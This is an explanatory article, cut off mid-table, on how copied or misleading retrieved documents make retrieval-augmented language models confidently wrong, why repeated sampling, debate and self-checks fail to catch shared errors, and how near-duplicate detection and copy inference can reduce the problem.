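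The confidence scores support this reading. Yigit-Sert rated the tone of each wrong answer by hand as 0 (hedged), 1 (neutral) or 2 (assertive). Confidence inflation is the average score for wrong answers under one set of passages minus the average for wrong answers under clean passages. With one misleading passage out of three, inflation was 1.17 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for Llama. With three misleading passages, it was 1.61 and 1.59. Because the scale ends at 2, inflation that high means the wrong answers after clean passages averaged about 0.4 or less, so most of them must have been hedged.

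Misleading passages thus added errors and also seem to have turned hesitant wrong answers into confident ones, though the measurement is rough. The prompt used to generate these passages specified a confident, encyclopedia-like tone, which the models may have copied along with the claim. The wrong answers being compared also differ between conditions. And because each added misleading passage replaced a clean one, the study shows the effect of changing the balance of evidence rather than the effect of repetition.

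### Does confidence rise when only copies are added?

Jain and Vedam come closest to measuring this. When they duplicated the key passage, Qwen3 8B's average confidence error on HotpotQA barely changed, from 0.422 to 0.424. GPT-5.2's rose from 0.309 to 0.338, which could be chance. On a second benchmark, Qwen3 8B's error rose from 0.399 to 0.448 as its accuracy fell from 54% to 51%.

These results don't rule out false confidence, because the flaw in the measure could have hidden a considerable increase in the model's confidence. Qwen3 8B answered 58.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly. If the copy had raised the model's confidence by 10 points on every answer, right or wrong, its confidence error would have fallen by only 0.1 × (0.585 − 0.415), or 0.017, which is within the study's margin of error.

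Duplication can also lower a model's confidence. In one example, Qwen3 8B correctly answered a question about the bands Badly Drawn Boy and Wolf Alice with a confidence of 0.9. After the duplication, it gave the same answer with a confidence of 0.5.

Other experiments, such as those of Liu and colleagues, found that copies made models favour an answer more strongly. That alone doesn't show miscalibration, which also depends on how often such answers are right. Ross and colleagues point out that fictional facts would suit this measurement well, because all of a model's confidence would have to come from the documents, but they report only whether the answers were correct. None of these studies increased the number of copies step by step while tracking both stated confidence and accuracy.

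They do establish that copies of a correct document leave accuracy nearly unchanged, so any confidence those copies add is unearned. For an underconfident model such as Llama 2, the added confidence might even reduce calibration error, but only because it happens to offset the model's underconfidence.

### Why weak evidence can replace abstention with a wrong answer

False confidence does most harm when the right response is to decline. Suppose that a correct answer earns 1 point, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs w points. An agent that believes its answer has probability p of being right expects p − w(1 − p) points from giving it, so it should answer only if

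p > w / (1 + w)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 4, and abstaining scores 0, an agent should answer only when its probability of being right is above 0.8. With a single report that is right 65% of the time, it should abstain. If it counts five copies of that report as independent, it calculates a probability of 0.96 and answers. The copies don't change the probability of being right, so its expected score is 0.65 − 4 × 0.35, or −0.75 points.

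Even a single document can have this effect if it is on the right topic. Yeh and Li gave Gemma 3 27B trivia questions it couldn't answer from prior knowledge. With a document picked at random, it abstained 98% of the time and answered wrongly 2% of the time. With a document that resembled the question but didn't contain the answer, it abstained 74% of the time and answered wrongly 25% of the time. On questions it had answered correctly without documents, it abstained 62% of the time when given a related but unhelpful document, answered wrongly 30% of the time and answered correctly less than 9% of the time.

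Yeh and Li looked for the cause in the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes at each layer. In Llama 4, prompts with random documents formed a separate cluster by the middle layers. Prompts with helpful and unhelpful documents on the same topic stayed mixed until much later, and even the last layer didn't fully separate them. The models could apparently detect text from the wrong subject much more easily than text that only looks like evidence.

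Rousseau and colleagues tested the same weakness in agents that search repeatedly. They replaced the search engine with a language model that wrote one short document for each query. The researchers could make the documents irrelevant, false, or apparently untrustworthy, as if from a clickbait site, while leaving the other properties intact. Twelve systems each answered 400 questions under seven conditions. The "accurate" documents weren't perfect, since human checkers judged them false in 13 of 69 assessments, but the contrast between conditions was large:

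| Agent | Wrong: reliable documents | Wrong: irrelevant | Wrong: false | Abstained: reliable documents | Abstained: irrelevant | Abstained: false |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, low effort | 15.0% | 24.8% | 26.0% | 14.0% | 44.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5 nano, low effort | 19.5% | 37.2% | 45.2% | 7.8% | 35.5% | 31.8% |
| SpiqaDR (3 billion parameters) | 30.5% | 52.2% | 79.8% | 8.5% | 38.0% | 15.2% |
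| Search-R1 (7 billion) | 19.5% | 79.2% | 89.5% | 0.2% | 0% | 0% |

SpiqaDR is the clearest example of wrong answers replacing abstentions. It abstained in 38% of runs when the documents were irrelevant, but in 15% when they were on topic but false, because the false documents gave it material for an answer. Wrong answers rose from 52% to 80%.

Search-R1 almost never abstained in any condition. Its developers trained it with rewards for correct answers in the right format, so neither a wrong answer nor an honest "I don't know" earned the reward for correctness. In the formula above, this sets both w and the threshold to 0, so the agent should answer whenever it has any chance of being right. Rousseau and colleagues suspect that such narrow rewards make agents brittle, though they didn't test training methods separately.

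At high effort, GPT-5 mini failed differently, running out of searches in 70% of runs with irrelevant documents and 64% of runs with false ones. Its wrong answers stayed between 4% and 8%. To compare such outcomes, Rousseau and colleagues devised a score that gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one, and 1 − ρ for abstaining or running out of searches, where ρ is the product of the shares of documents that are trustworthy, relevant and factual. If every document is false, ρ is 0 and abstaining scores 1. Across the conditions in which one of the three properties was entirely missing, low-effort GPT-5 mini and Search-R1 had similar average accuracy, at 41% and 35%, but their average scores were 0.90 and 0.37.

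Noticing a problem wasn't enough to prevent wrong answers. When all the documents were irrelevant, SpiqaDR's reasoning mentioned irrelevance in nearly every sampled step on HotpotQA, but the agent still answered wrongly in more than half of such runs across both benchmarks. How untrustworthy a page looked had even less effect on some agents. Search-R1 answered 79% of questions correctly from clickbait pages and 80% from respectable-looking ones. The clickbait in that test was accurate, so ignoring its appearance did no harm, but the same habit would be harmful on the open web.

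In another condition, each document had an even chance of being true or false. The true documents all drew on the same evidence, but the researchers didn't make the false ones agree. An agent could therefore search several times and trust the claims that stayed the same. GPT-5 mini at medium effort answered 68% correctly in this condition, and Search-R1 answered 51%. This strategy would fail if the search returned copies of one false page, because the false claim would also stay the same.

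## What does agreement show when every answer rests on the same documents?

A system in use has no answer key, so developers often test an answer by asking for it again. They may take the majority of several answers, reword the question and repeat the search, ask the model to verify its answer, or have several models debate. All four checks treat agreement as a sign of correctness. They can remove errors that vary between attempts, but an error in the documents will usually remain if every attempt uses those documents.

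### Taking the majority of several answers

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so one prompt can produce different answers. In the method known as self-consistency, the system collects several answers and returns the most common one. If N is odd and each answer is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that most of them are wrong is

Σ (N choose k) × pᵏ × (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed from k = (N + 1)/2 to N

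For p = 0.3, this comes to 22% with three answers, 16% with five and 5% with 15. Xie and Sun (2026) use this formula in *Mitigating Hallucination on Hallucination in RAG via Ensemble Voting* to explain why voting helps. They add that correlated errors weaken the benefit, through the same factor that appears in Clemen and Winkler's formula.

A 30% error rate can also come from repeated errors on the same questions, which voting can't fix. Suppose a system always answers 70% of questions correctly and always gets the other 30% wrong because the top search result for them is wrong. A vote over 15 answers to each question would still get 30% wrong. Voting does harm when a model's most likely answer is wrong, because extra samples then "only reinforce the wrong vote" (*When Self-Consistency Backfires*, 2026).

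In a retrieval system, the samples usually share their documents. Julka (2026), in *When Confidence Takes the Wrong Path*, writes the chance of an answer as

P(answer | question) = Σ P(answer | question, c) × P(c | question)

where each c is a set of documents that the search might return. If the search nearly always returns the same set, only one term matters, and asking again varies only what the model does with those documents. Julka gives the example of a question about which pharaoh the temple in front of the Osireion honours. The retriever fixes on Ramesses II, the pharaoh of a neighbouring temple, and all five samples name him. The right answer is Seti I.

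Julka had GPT-4o-mini answer questions from five datasets five times each and counted the wrong answers on which all five samples agreed. These made up 59% of the errors with ordinary retrieval and 42% with a system that also searched a graph of linked facts. More samples helped only a little. On one dataset, 79% of the errors with ordinary retrieval were unanimous after five samples, and 68% were unanimous in a test with 20 samples. Counting votes can't reveal these unanimous errors, whatever their cause. Some may come from the model's training or from ambiguous questions, so Julka treats the figures as an upper limit on the errors that fixed retrieval causes.

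Some systems use an even weaker form of agreement to save computation. They read the model's answer at several points in one chain of reasoning and end the reasoning when the answer no longer changes. *Stable Answers, Unfinished Reasoning* (2026) argues that agreement among these answers isn't corroboration, because they share most of their reasoning.

### What a unanimity test lets through

An invented example shows how much a unanimity test can miss. A system answers each of 100 questions several times and accepts an answer only if all the samples for that question agree. The search finds good evidence for 70 questions, results dominated by copies of one wrong page for 20, and no evidence for 10.

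| Search results | Questions | Unanimous answers | Right and unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good evidence | 70 | 68 | 68 |
| Copies of one wrong page | 20 | 18 | 0 |
| No evidence | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 100 | 86 | 68 |

The test accepts 86 answers, of which 68, or 79%, are right. The system would have scored 70% if it had answered everything and been right only where it had good evidence. The test rejects all ten guesses and only two right answers. But about one in five of the accepted answers is still wrong, and a user who learns that every sample agreed will probably expect fewer errors than that.

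Bayes' rule explains why the improvement is so small. The samples agree on 97% of the questions with good evidence (68 of 70) and on 60% of the others (18 of 30). Agreement therefore multiplies the odds of a right answer by only 1.6, from 70/30 to 68/18. The test's reliability also depends on how many questions have copied errors. If 10 questions had copied errors and 20 had no evidence, the test would be right 88% of the time. If 40 had copied errors, 50 had good evidence and 10 had none, it would be right 57% of the time. A developer therefore can't assume that reliability measured on one collection of documents holds for another.

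The bottom row of the table is too favorable, because models can also be unanimous without evidence. In one stress test, Julka removed the system's fallback searches, so it often retrieved nothing. On the clinical questions, all 48 unanimous errors occurred when the search returned no documents. In each case, the model answered from prior knowledge and made the same mistake five times.

Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, found a similar problem in models that had no documents. Fifty-three participants in a graduate course collected 50 answers per question from models in the GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Its majority answers were wrong 52% of the time overall, so strong agreement hardly separated right answers from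 wrong ones. Agreement was more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini when it reasoned before answering. Its majority answers were wrong 42% of the time overall, but only 28% of the time when agreement was strong. Newer models would do better on these questions, but the comparison shows that a more consistent model isn't necessarily more accurate.

### Where voting helps

Voting does remove errors of sampling, and for search agents the gain can be large. Separate runs of an agent can send different queries and read different pages, so they depend on each other less than samples from one fixed context. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports results for Tongyi DeepResearch on BrowseComp-Plus:

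| Method | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One run | 59.2% |
| Most confident of eight runs | 60.7% |
| Majority of eight runs | 67.3% |
| Majority, with more weight for runs better grounded in what they retrieved | 74.0% |
| At least one of eight runs correct | 86.7% |

A simple majority vote gained 8 points. On another 19% of questions, at least one run found the right answer but the vote didn't select it. Variety alone doesn't solve this. *When More Rollouts Add No Support* describes a method that spreads a model's attempts over different lines of reasoning, and reports that at least one of 16 attempts was right on 91.0% of questions, but the majority was right on only 65.2%.

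Picking the most confident run hardly helped, and it worked slightly worse with eight runs than with four, because a larger set is more likely to include a confidently wrong run. In an example from *LODESTAR* (2026), a model read ten passages separately and was least uncertain after a misleading one, so picking its most confident response gave the wrong answer.

Xie and Sun tested voting within a retrieval system. Three instances of Llama 3.1 8B each wrote a query, the system pooled the results, and three instances answered from the same pool. The majority answer won. They compared this with ordinary RAG on 500 questions from each of six datasets:

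| Dataset | Ordinary RAG | Pooled searches and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| 2WikiMultihopQA | 14.8% | 28.6% |
| HotpotQA | 25.8% | 29.8% |
| PopQA | 37.6% | 38.9% |
| TriviaQA | 60.8% | 61.1% |
| Natural Questions | 38.2% | 37.2% |
| StrategyQA | 62.6% | 61.6% |

The two clear gains are on 2WikiMultihopQA and HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from several articles. Three queries are more likely than one to find all of those facts, so the wider search may explain more of the gain than the vote does, though the results don't separate the two effects. Going from three to seven instances added 2.1 points on TriviaQA, where most answers were right and the formula for independent errors would predict a gain of about 5. It added 0.9 points on HotpotQA, where most answers were wrong and the formula would predict a loss, so the extra queries may have helped there.

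### Rewording the question and searching again

Rewording a query can reveal an error that depended on the original wording, such as when the search missed the best page because that page used a different term. But if a page containing an error ranks highly under every wording, as in the Tarnbrook searches, rewording can't reveal the error.

Interpreting an unchanged answer therefore requires knowing whether the documents changed. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) measures retriever consistency and generator consistency separately. Retriever consistency is the overlap between the documents that different wordings of a question return, and generator consistency is the similarity of the answers when the documents stay fixed. If the overlap is high, searching again does little more than sample another answer from mostly the same documents.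 In one of Julka's tests, the graph system repeated its search for every sample but started from almost exactly the same entities each time. Among its wrong answers, those with more overlap between searches also varied less.

*CQC-RAG* (2026) rewords a question several ways, reranks one shared pool of documents for each version, and picks the answer whose confidence stays most stable. The idea is that an irrelevant passage may rank highly for one wording but not for others, whereas good evidence should rank highly for all of them. The method improved reliability on several question-answering benchmarks. But copies of a wrong page are relevant to every version of the question, so the wrong answer would look stable too.

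Developers can also train for consistency directly. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* rewards a model when its answers to reworded questions resemble each other. This is useful if two customers should get the same reply, but after such training, agreement among the model's answers is a weaker sign that they are right.

### Asking a model to check its own answer

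A model that rereads its work can catch an arithmetic error, a misread passage or an answer that ignores part of the question, but it can also change a right answer to a wrong one. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) calls a change from wrong to right a rescue and the reverse a regression. Accuracy reflects only the difference between the two. A check with ten rescues and eight regressions raises accuracy by the same amount as one with two rescues and no regressions. If the documents are wrong, rereading them won't help. The Tarnbrook agent could check its answer against all eight passages and find that they all supported 1926.

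A model may check an answer correctly without the check affecting what it does. Kawada and Kellis show this in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* by testing three abilities in separate trials. In the generation trials, a model solved a problem alone. In the checking trials, it judged whether a proposed answer was valid. In the use trials, it had to solve the original problem with the same proposed answer included in a user's message or a tool's output.

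The clearest results come from logic puzzles in which a model must set a list of variables to true or false so that every condition holds. Solving such a puzzle can be hard, but checking a proposed solution only requires going through the conditions. When given room to work through the conditions, 11 of the 12 models rejected at least 90% of the invalid solutions, and the twelfth rejected 73%. In the use trials, the models nevertheless adopted 93% to 100% of the solutions they had rejected. Qwen3-32B adopted every invalid solution after rejecting all of them. Most puzzles had several valid solutions, but the models almost never offered one instead.

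These figures show that a model that can check an answer won't necessarily do so when its task is to solve the problem. The models checked and solved in separate trials, so the figures don't show a model rejecting an answer and then using it in the same response. The rejection rates may also overstate how well the models could check. The trials that gave them room to work contained only invalid solutions, so a model that always answered "invalid" would have scored 100%. But when Kawada and Kellis asked about individual conditions, 11 models had a balanced accuracy between 67% and 100%, compared with 50% for guessing, so most had some real ability to check.

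The same pattern appeared on scientific problems, but less uniformly. Where the models could check answers reasonably well, they adopted between 42% and 99% of the wrong answers they had rejected. One model, Gemma 4 31B, did better when its working was long, adopting 21% of wrong answers compared with 45% when it was short. Most of the other models wrote almost no working, though they had room for it.

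A model's verdict on a value can also depend on whether it is asked before or after it answers. Kawada and Kellis altered the internal state of Llama 3.1 8B so that it stopped adopting the values it was shown. The altered model still called 58 of the 60 values correct when asked before answering, but called all 60 incorrect when asked afterwards. A model's later verdict may therefore just follow from its answer. A developer can reduce both problems by running the check as a separate step and having the software block any answer that fails.

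### Debate and second opinions

In a typical debate, several models answer separately, read each other's answers, revise their own and vote. One model's answer can include a fact or condition that another missed. If they all read the same wrong page, or learned the same mistake in training, the debate gives them no basis for correcting the error.

*The Consistency Illusion* (Wang and Yang, 2026) examines whether medical AI agents that agree on an answer also agree on the reasons. In one example, three agents all recommend atropine for a slow heartbeat but give incompatible accounts of how it works. At most one account can be right, so at least two of the agents reached the answer through faulty reasoning, and their votes are weaker evidence for it than they seem.

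Wang and Yang had three agents debate for one round and compared the reasoning of those that chose the majority answer. On MedThink-Bench, a set of medical questions with expert explanations, the share of matched reasoning steps that contradicted each other fell from 14.4% to 5.4%. The similarity of the agents' reasoning also fell, from 0.801 to 0.769. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, similarity fell less, from 0.801 to 0.787.

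The drop in contradictions is less certain than the drop in similarity. After debate, about 15% of questions had no majority and were left out of the comparison, and these were probably the harder ones. Counting them all as contradictions would make debate look worse than independent voting. Leaving out hard questions should have made the remaining reasoning more alike, so it doesn't explain the drop in similarity. A stricter format, in which agents had to name a supporting fact and respond to each other's claims, raised similarity to 0.914. This format makes the reasoning easier to compare, but agents that copied one another would also score highly.

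Agents can also spread mistakes by communicating during a search. In *ArcticSwarm*, Yoon, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a system in which up to 16 agents post findings to a shared board. When every agent could read the board while searching, teams that began with a wrong candidate kept it 32.2% of the time. When the system could stop some agents from reading the board, the figure fell to 22.3% and accuracy rose by 3.8 points.

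Using models from different companies does not make their errors fully independent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions, without retrieval. On one leaderboard of 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another, with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random. More accurate models shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for whether the models came from the same developer.

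Some of this agreement may come from the questions. Many models would choose a plausible wrong option, as many people would. If the answer key is wrong, good models that all chose the right answer would also appear to share an error. Agreement can therefore easily exceed the random baseline. But plausible errors are the ones a second model needs to catch. Kim and colleagues also found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct when it would have made the same mistakes.

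*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows how shared errors affect voting. When models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. The majority of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. Shared errors only partly explain this gap, because the vote also counted weak and strong models equally. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but counting votes doesn't identify which model to believe.

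### When a second check adds evidence

A second check adds evidence when its result would probably be different if the answer were wrong. This applies Goldman's condition for a second speaker to a search. The system can meet the condition by looking in different places, looking for different information, or using sources closer to the event.

A different collection of documents helps if the original error hasn't spread to it. For the Tarnbrook footbridge, a newspaper archive would help, but a second search engine covering the same websites probably wouldn't.

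A query can also look for what one would expect to find if the answer were wrong. The Tarnbrook agent did the opposite when it put 1926 in its query. It could have searched for how people crossed the river at Tarnbrook in 1930. Accounts from that year might mention the bridge if it opened in 1926, but would mention only the ferry if it opened in 1936.

The most direct check is a primary record, made by someone who witnessed the event or took part in it. The account by the reporter who attended the opening in June 1936 was written before the history society's website existed, so the volunteer's typing error can't have affected it, though it may contain errors of its own.

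In the 100-question example, suppose the system checks its 86 unanimous answers against a separate archive. The archive supports 64 of the 68 right answers and, because some errors have spread there too, 6 of the 18 wrong ones. Of these 70 supported answers, 91% are right. Repeating the original search would have confirmed nearly all 86 and left the share of right answers near 79%.

Yoon and colleagues' system includes a related check. It normally answers only after two kinds of reviewer that have seen different evidence approve, and an objection can reopen the search. The full system scored 82.6% on BrowseComp-Plus, against 62.5% for a majority vote that used the same number of tokens. Removing the reviews lowered accuracy by 5.9 points. However, all the reviewers searched one fixed collection, so this shows that they found evidence the others had missed, not that they could detect an error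 repeated throughout it.

Julka tested a stricter rule that accepts an answer only if the samples largely agree, the retrieved passages don't contradict it, and the graph of facts connects it to the question. Only 7.7% of answers passed, but 91.9% of those were right, compared with 69.7% of all answers. Without the clinical dataset, which Julka had used to tune the graph measure, 31 of the 38 accepted answers (82%) were right. A wrong answer about the Baltic Cup football tournament looked safe on all three measures because the retrieved material supported it. An answer based on copies of a wrong page could pass the first two tests in the same way, and the third as well if the system had built its graph from those copies.

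## Can copies be recognised and merged before the model reads them?

Software can find copies and lightly edited reprints reliably and with little computation. It can also catch most rewrites by language models, but it misses most stories that different journalists wrote from the same press release or agency report. Removing the copies it finds makes judge models accept fewer repeated falsehoods, though they usually accept slightly fewer true claims too.

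Search products already in use need this kind of filter. Zhao, Hao and colleagues examined 256 answers from Yuanbao, Tencent's search assistant, that had already passed a correctness check (*Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents*, 2026). In 33% of them, the assistant cited several pages that traced back to one origin.

### Measuring shared wording

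A common way to find near-copies comes from Broder, in *On the resemblance and containment of documents* (1997). It treats each document as a set of short word sequences, called shingles. Suppose the Tarnbrook history society's page says "The Tarnbrook footbridge opened in 1926 and replaced the old ferry", and the tourist board's version has "old rowing ferry" at the end. The society's sentence contains seven five-word sequences and the board's contains eight. Six appear in both, and there are nine different sequences in total. The Jaccard overlap is the number shared divided by the total:

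J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B| = 6/9 = 0.67

If the travel blog says "Until 1926, people at Tarnbrook crossed by ferry", it shares no five-word sequence with either, so its overlap is 0.

Comparing every pair of documents directly would take too long, since 200,000 articles make about 20 billion pairs. MinHash replaces each document with a short list of numbers. A hash function gives every word sequence a fixed but effectively random number, and the software keeps the smallest number in each document. Each of the nine sequences in the Tarnbrook example is equally likely to have the smallest number overall. The two documents' minimums match exactly when that sequence is one of the six they share, so the probability of a match is 6/9, which is the Jaccard overlap.

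With 64 hash functions, about 43 of the 64 minimums should match, and the resulting estimate is typically off by about 0.06. Broder's original version keeps many of the smallest numbers from a single random ordering for the same purpose. Locality-sensitive hashing sorts the lists so that the software compares only documents whose lists partly agree.

The method works at the scale of the web. Broder reports a test on more than 30 million web pages, which found that 12.3 million belonged to groups of identical or closely similar documents.

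### How much news is copied

Metales and colleagues applied MinHash to a random sample of 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets, published between 2017 and 2019. They compared the first 2,000 characters of each article and linked two articles from different outlets if their estimated overlap was at least 0.6. They found that 18.9% of the articles had a near-copy at another outlet. The share in the full collection was probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of it and left out many of the matching articles.

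To find out why the articles matched, the researchers labelled 150 of the linked pairs:

| Reason for the match | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Same news-agency story | 52 |
| Outlets with the same owner | 40 |
| Syndicated or licensed content | 22 |
| Same press release | 8 |
| Republished by an aggregator | 1 |
| Not a copy | 27 |

An AI assistant drafted these labels. Two of the researchers then labelled 100 pairs, some of them unlinked, without seeing the drafts. They agreed with each other every time on whether a pair was a real case of copying.

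All 27 false matches came from shared boilerplate, such as login pages and report templates. Deleting every line that appeared in at least 20 articles removed most of them. After that, 116 of the 119 remaining matches were real, but the software no longer found seven other real ones.

Metales and colleagues also made their own copies of 200 articles. For one set, they removed the agency credit and first line and cut the last 30%, as a newspaper might when it shortens an agency story. The software linked 92% of these to their originals. For the other set, three language models each rewrote the articles, keeping every fact, name and number. The software linked none of the 600 rewrites. The news sample predates the spread of such models, so the same measurement on current news could miss many more copies.

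### Rewrites that keep the names

A rewriter who wants to preserve the facts has to keep most of the names and numbers, while a reporter who gathers information separately usually adds new ones. Metales and colleagues therefore measure the share of a later report's names, numbers, dates and quotations that don't appear in an earlier one:

N(r | o) = |E(r) \ E(o)| / |E(r)|

Here o is the earlier report, r the later one, and E the set of such items in a report. The software treats r as a copy if N is below 0.4.

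Suppose a news agency reports that the Tarnbrook footbridge has closed for repairs. Its story contains six items, which are Tarnbrook, the county council, the engineer Ruth Adair, Monday, 12 cracks and £40,000. A later story shares none of its phrases but contains Tarnbrook, the county council, Ruth Adair, £40,000 and Thursday. Only Thursday is new, so N, the share of its items that are new, is 1/5, or 0.2, and the software flags the story as a copy. If a reporter had visited the bridge, the story might have repeated three of the agency's items and added a shopkeeper's name, a quotation and four other details, making N 6/9, or 0.67.

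The invented numbers are close to the typical values in the tests:

| Later report | Median N | Flagged as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite by phi4 | 0.21 | 91% |
| Rewrite by phi4 with invented details added | 0.31 | 74% |
| Ordinary news story from the same source | 0.57 | 17% |
| Independent report of the same event | 0.68 | 1% |

The last two rows come from 63 same-source pairs and 100 independent pairs. The test also flagged 81% of the rewrites by Llama 3.2 and 90% of those by Gemini 2.5 Flash. If the threshold were raised to 0.5, the test would catch 30% of the same-source stories but also flag five of the 100 independent reports.

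The low rate for same-source stories is a serious gap because journalists write such stories every day. A journalist who starts from a press release often adds a local name or phones someone for a comment. Part of the article is new reporting, but the claim that matters may still come from the press release. A score for the whole article can't separate the new reporting from the copied claim. It also doesn't account for what the articles say about the names, so "the minister confirmed" and "the minister denied" look the same.

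A similarity measure that gives more weight to rare words recognised machine rewrites about as well as the name-based measures did. For same-source stories, five-word overlap worked best. It scored a random same-source pair higher than a random independent pair 90% of the time, compared with about 62% for the name-based measures. Some of these stories keep long passages of the original, although not enough to reach the 0.6 threshold. Because different measures work better for different kinds of copy, a developer would do better to combine several than to rely on one.

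A language model can also read the pages and judge which ones share an origin. Zhao and colleagues tested this alongside other judgements about a cited answer, such as whether the sources support the claim and whether they conflict. The best untrained model reached the right overall verdict in 87% of 1,160 test cases, compared with 52% for Qwen3-32B. The best model also wrote more than 13,000 tokens per case, which makes it far slower than comparing lists of numbers. Models and experts produced the reference verdicts by reading the same pages, so the scores can't show how often everyone missed a page's real source.

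### Showing the judge one report per group

Metales and colleagues then tested whether merging copies changes what a judge accepts. They simulated a month of news for a system that learns from claims its judge approves. Each false claim had one origin and ten exact copies, while each true claim came from one to three independent origins. The judge saw either all the reports, up to a limit of ten, or only the earliest report from each group of copies the software had linked. The simulation missed 8% of the copies at random to represent the software's mistakes.

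| Judge | Copied falsehoods accepted: all reports | One per group | True claims accepted: all reports | One per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 56% | 35% | 28% | 24% |
| phi4 | 57% | 33% | 51% | 50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75% | 65% | 85% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 47% | 69% | 67% |

Merging copies lowered the judges' acceptance rate for copied false claims by 10 to 24 percentage points, and for true claims by at most 4.2 points. It helped Gemini 2.5 Flash least because, as in the earlier judge experiment, that model usually accepted a claim backed by a single report.

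In a second experiment, the researchers inserted the claims into 15,084 real news articles and ran the software on them. This time it used both word overlap and the test based on names.

| Claims | phi4: all reports | phi4: one per group | Llama 3.2: all reports | Llama 3.2: one per group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False, reprinted | 57% | 9% | 56% | 7% |
| False, rewritten | 67% | 14% | 62% | 9% |
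| False, rewritten with invented details | 67% | 34% | 62% | 25% |
| False, from two colluding outlets | 62% | 61% | 30% | 30% |
| True | 51% | 49% | 34% | 24% |

The first row overstates the benefit, because the reprints came from groups that the same software had found earlier. The results for rewrites don't have this problem, but the rewrites all derive from only 20 original articles. Removing copies cut Llama 3.2's acceptance of true claims by 10 points, far more than in the simulation, apparently because the copies had led it to accept many of those claims.

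### Why counting groups isn't enough

A system could skip the judge and accept any claim that two separate groups report. In the simulation, this rule accepted 57% of the copied falsehoods. The software links each copy with probability 0.92, and a single missed copy looks like a second source. With ten copies, the chance of at least one miss is

1 − 0.92¹⁰ = 0.57

With 20 copies the chance is 81%, and with 50 it is 98%, so anyone spreading a false claim can defeat the rule by publishing more copies. To keep the chance at 5% with ten copies, the software would have to link 99.5% of copies. The rule also rejected half of the true claims, because only one origin had reported them.

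The formula assumes that misses are independent. When Metales and colleagues had phi4 write ten versions of each of 20 articles, the test based on names missed 6% of the versions. If those misses had been independent, the test would have missed at least one version of 46% of the articles. It did so for only 15%, because the misses were concentrated in a few articles. The risk was therefore lower than the formula predicts, but someone who found an article that the test handled badly could exploit it repeatedly.

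Better copy detection would not stop colluding outlets, because they don't copy each other. In the experiment with real articles, the two-group rule accepted 99% of the colluding outlets' claims. Metales and colleagues suggest looking for evidence outside the wording, such as agency credits, ownership records, publication times and errors that several outlets share.

### Inferring copying from shared mistakes

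Shared errors help identify copying because a question usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones. Two careful, independent sources will agree on most true answers but should rarely make the same mistake. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), used this idea in a method that compares two sources' answers across many questions.

Let ε be the chance that an independent source gets an answer wrong, n the number of equally likely wrong answers, and c the chance that a copier copied any particular answer. Each answer then multiplies the odds that one source copied from the other:

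| What the two sources give | Factor | With ε = 0.2, n = 100, c = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The same right answer | 1 + cε/(1 − ε) | 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | cn/ε + 1 − c | 400 |
| Different answers | 1 − c | 0.2 |

Suppose two websites each list the opening years of ten bridges, and the starting probability of copying is 20%, or odds of 0.25. If they give the same right year for eight bridges and different years for two, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁸ × 0.2² = 0.04, a probability of about 4%. If one of the eight shared years is wrong, the odds become 0.25 × 1.2⁷ × 400 × 0.2² = 14, or 93%. A shared mistake is weaker evidence of copying if that wrong answer is especially common, such as an outdated address that many sources would give anyway.

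To estimate copying, one must know which answers are wrong, which in turn depends on knowing who copied. Dong and colleagues' algorithm therefore alternates between the two, estimating the copying, taking a vote that discounts suspected copies, and using the result to estimate the copying again. A suspected copier still gets part of a vote. If three sources agree and each pair has a 40% chance of being linked by copying, the second source counts as 1 − 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.68 of a vote and the third as 0.68², or 0.46.

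They tested this on author lists from 877 online bookstores, which often disagreed. For 100 books whose covers they could check, a simple majority vote gave the right list for 71%. Discounting copies raised this to 83%. Also accounting for each store's accuracy and for similar spellings raised it to 89%.

The method is vulnerable to copiers who hide their copying. In a simulation with 25 ordinary sources, even 1,000 falsifiers couldn't overturn one true answer if they copied everything from each other. When they copied only half of their answers and filled in the rest at random, six were enough to overturn it. Four were enough if the falsifier the others copied was right about everything else.

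A search agent that reads five pages about one bridge has too few answers to detect copying from shared mistakes. A search company could look for these mistakes across whole websites in advance and store the results. That would be most practical for structured facts such as dates, prices and addresses, because software can easily tell whether two answers match.

### Choosing varied passages

Many retrieval systems already include a feature that reduces repetition, called maximal marginal relevance (MMR). Carbonell and Goldstein (1998), in *The Use of MMR, Diversity-Based Reranking for Reordering Documents and Producing Summaries*, designed it to give readers a wider range of results. The system picks passages one at a time, and each time takes the passage p with the highest value of

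λ × sim(p, question) − (1 − λ) × max sim(p, s)

where the maximum is over every passage s that it has already picked. If λ is 1, this is an ordinary relevance ranking, and lower values favour variety. *Beyond Single Embeddings* (2025), which uses MMR as a point of comparison, tries values of 0.5, 0.75 and 0.9.

With λ at 0.75, four invented candidates for second place might score as follows:

| Candidate | Similarity to the question | Similarity to the first pick | Score |
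|---|---|---|---|
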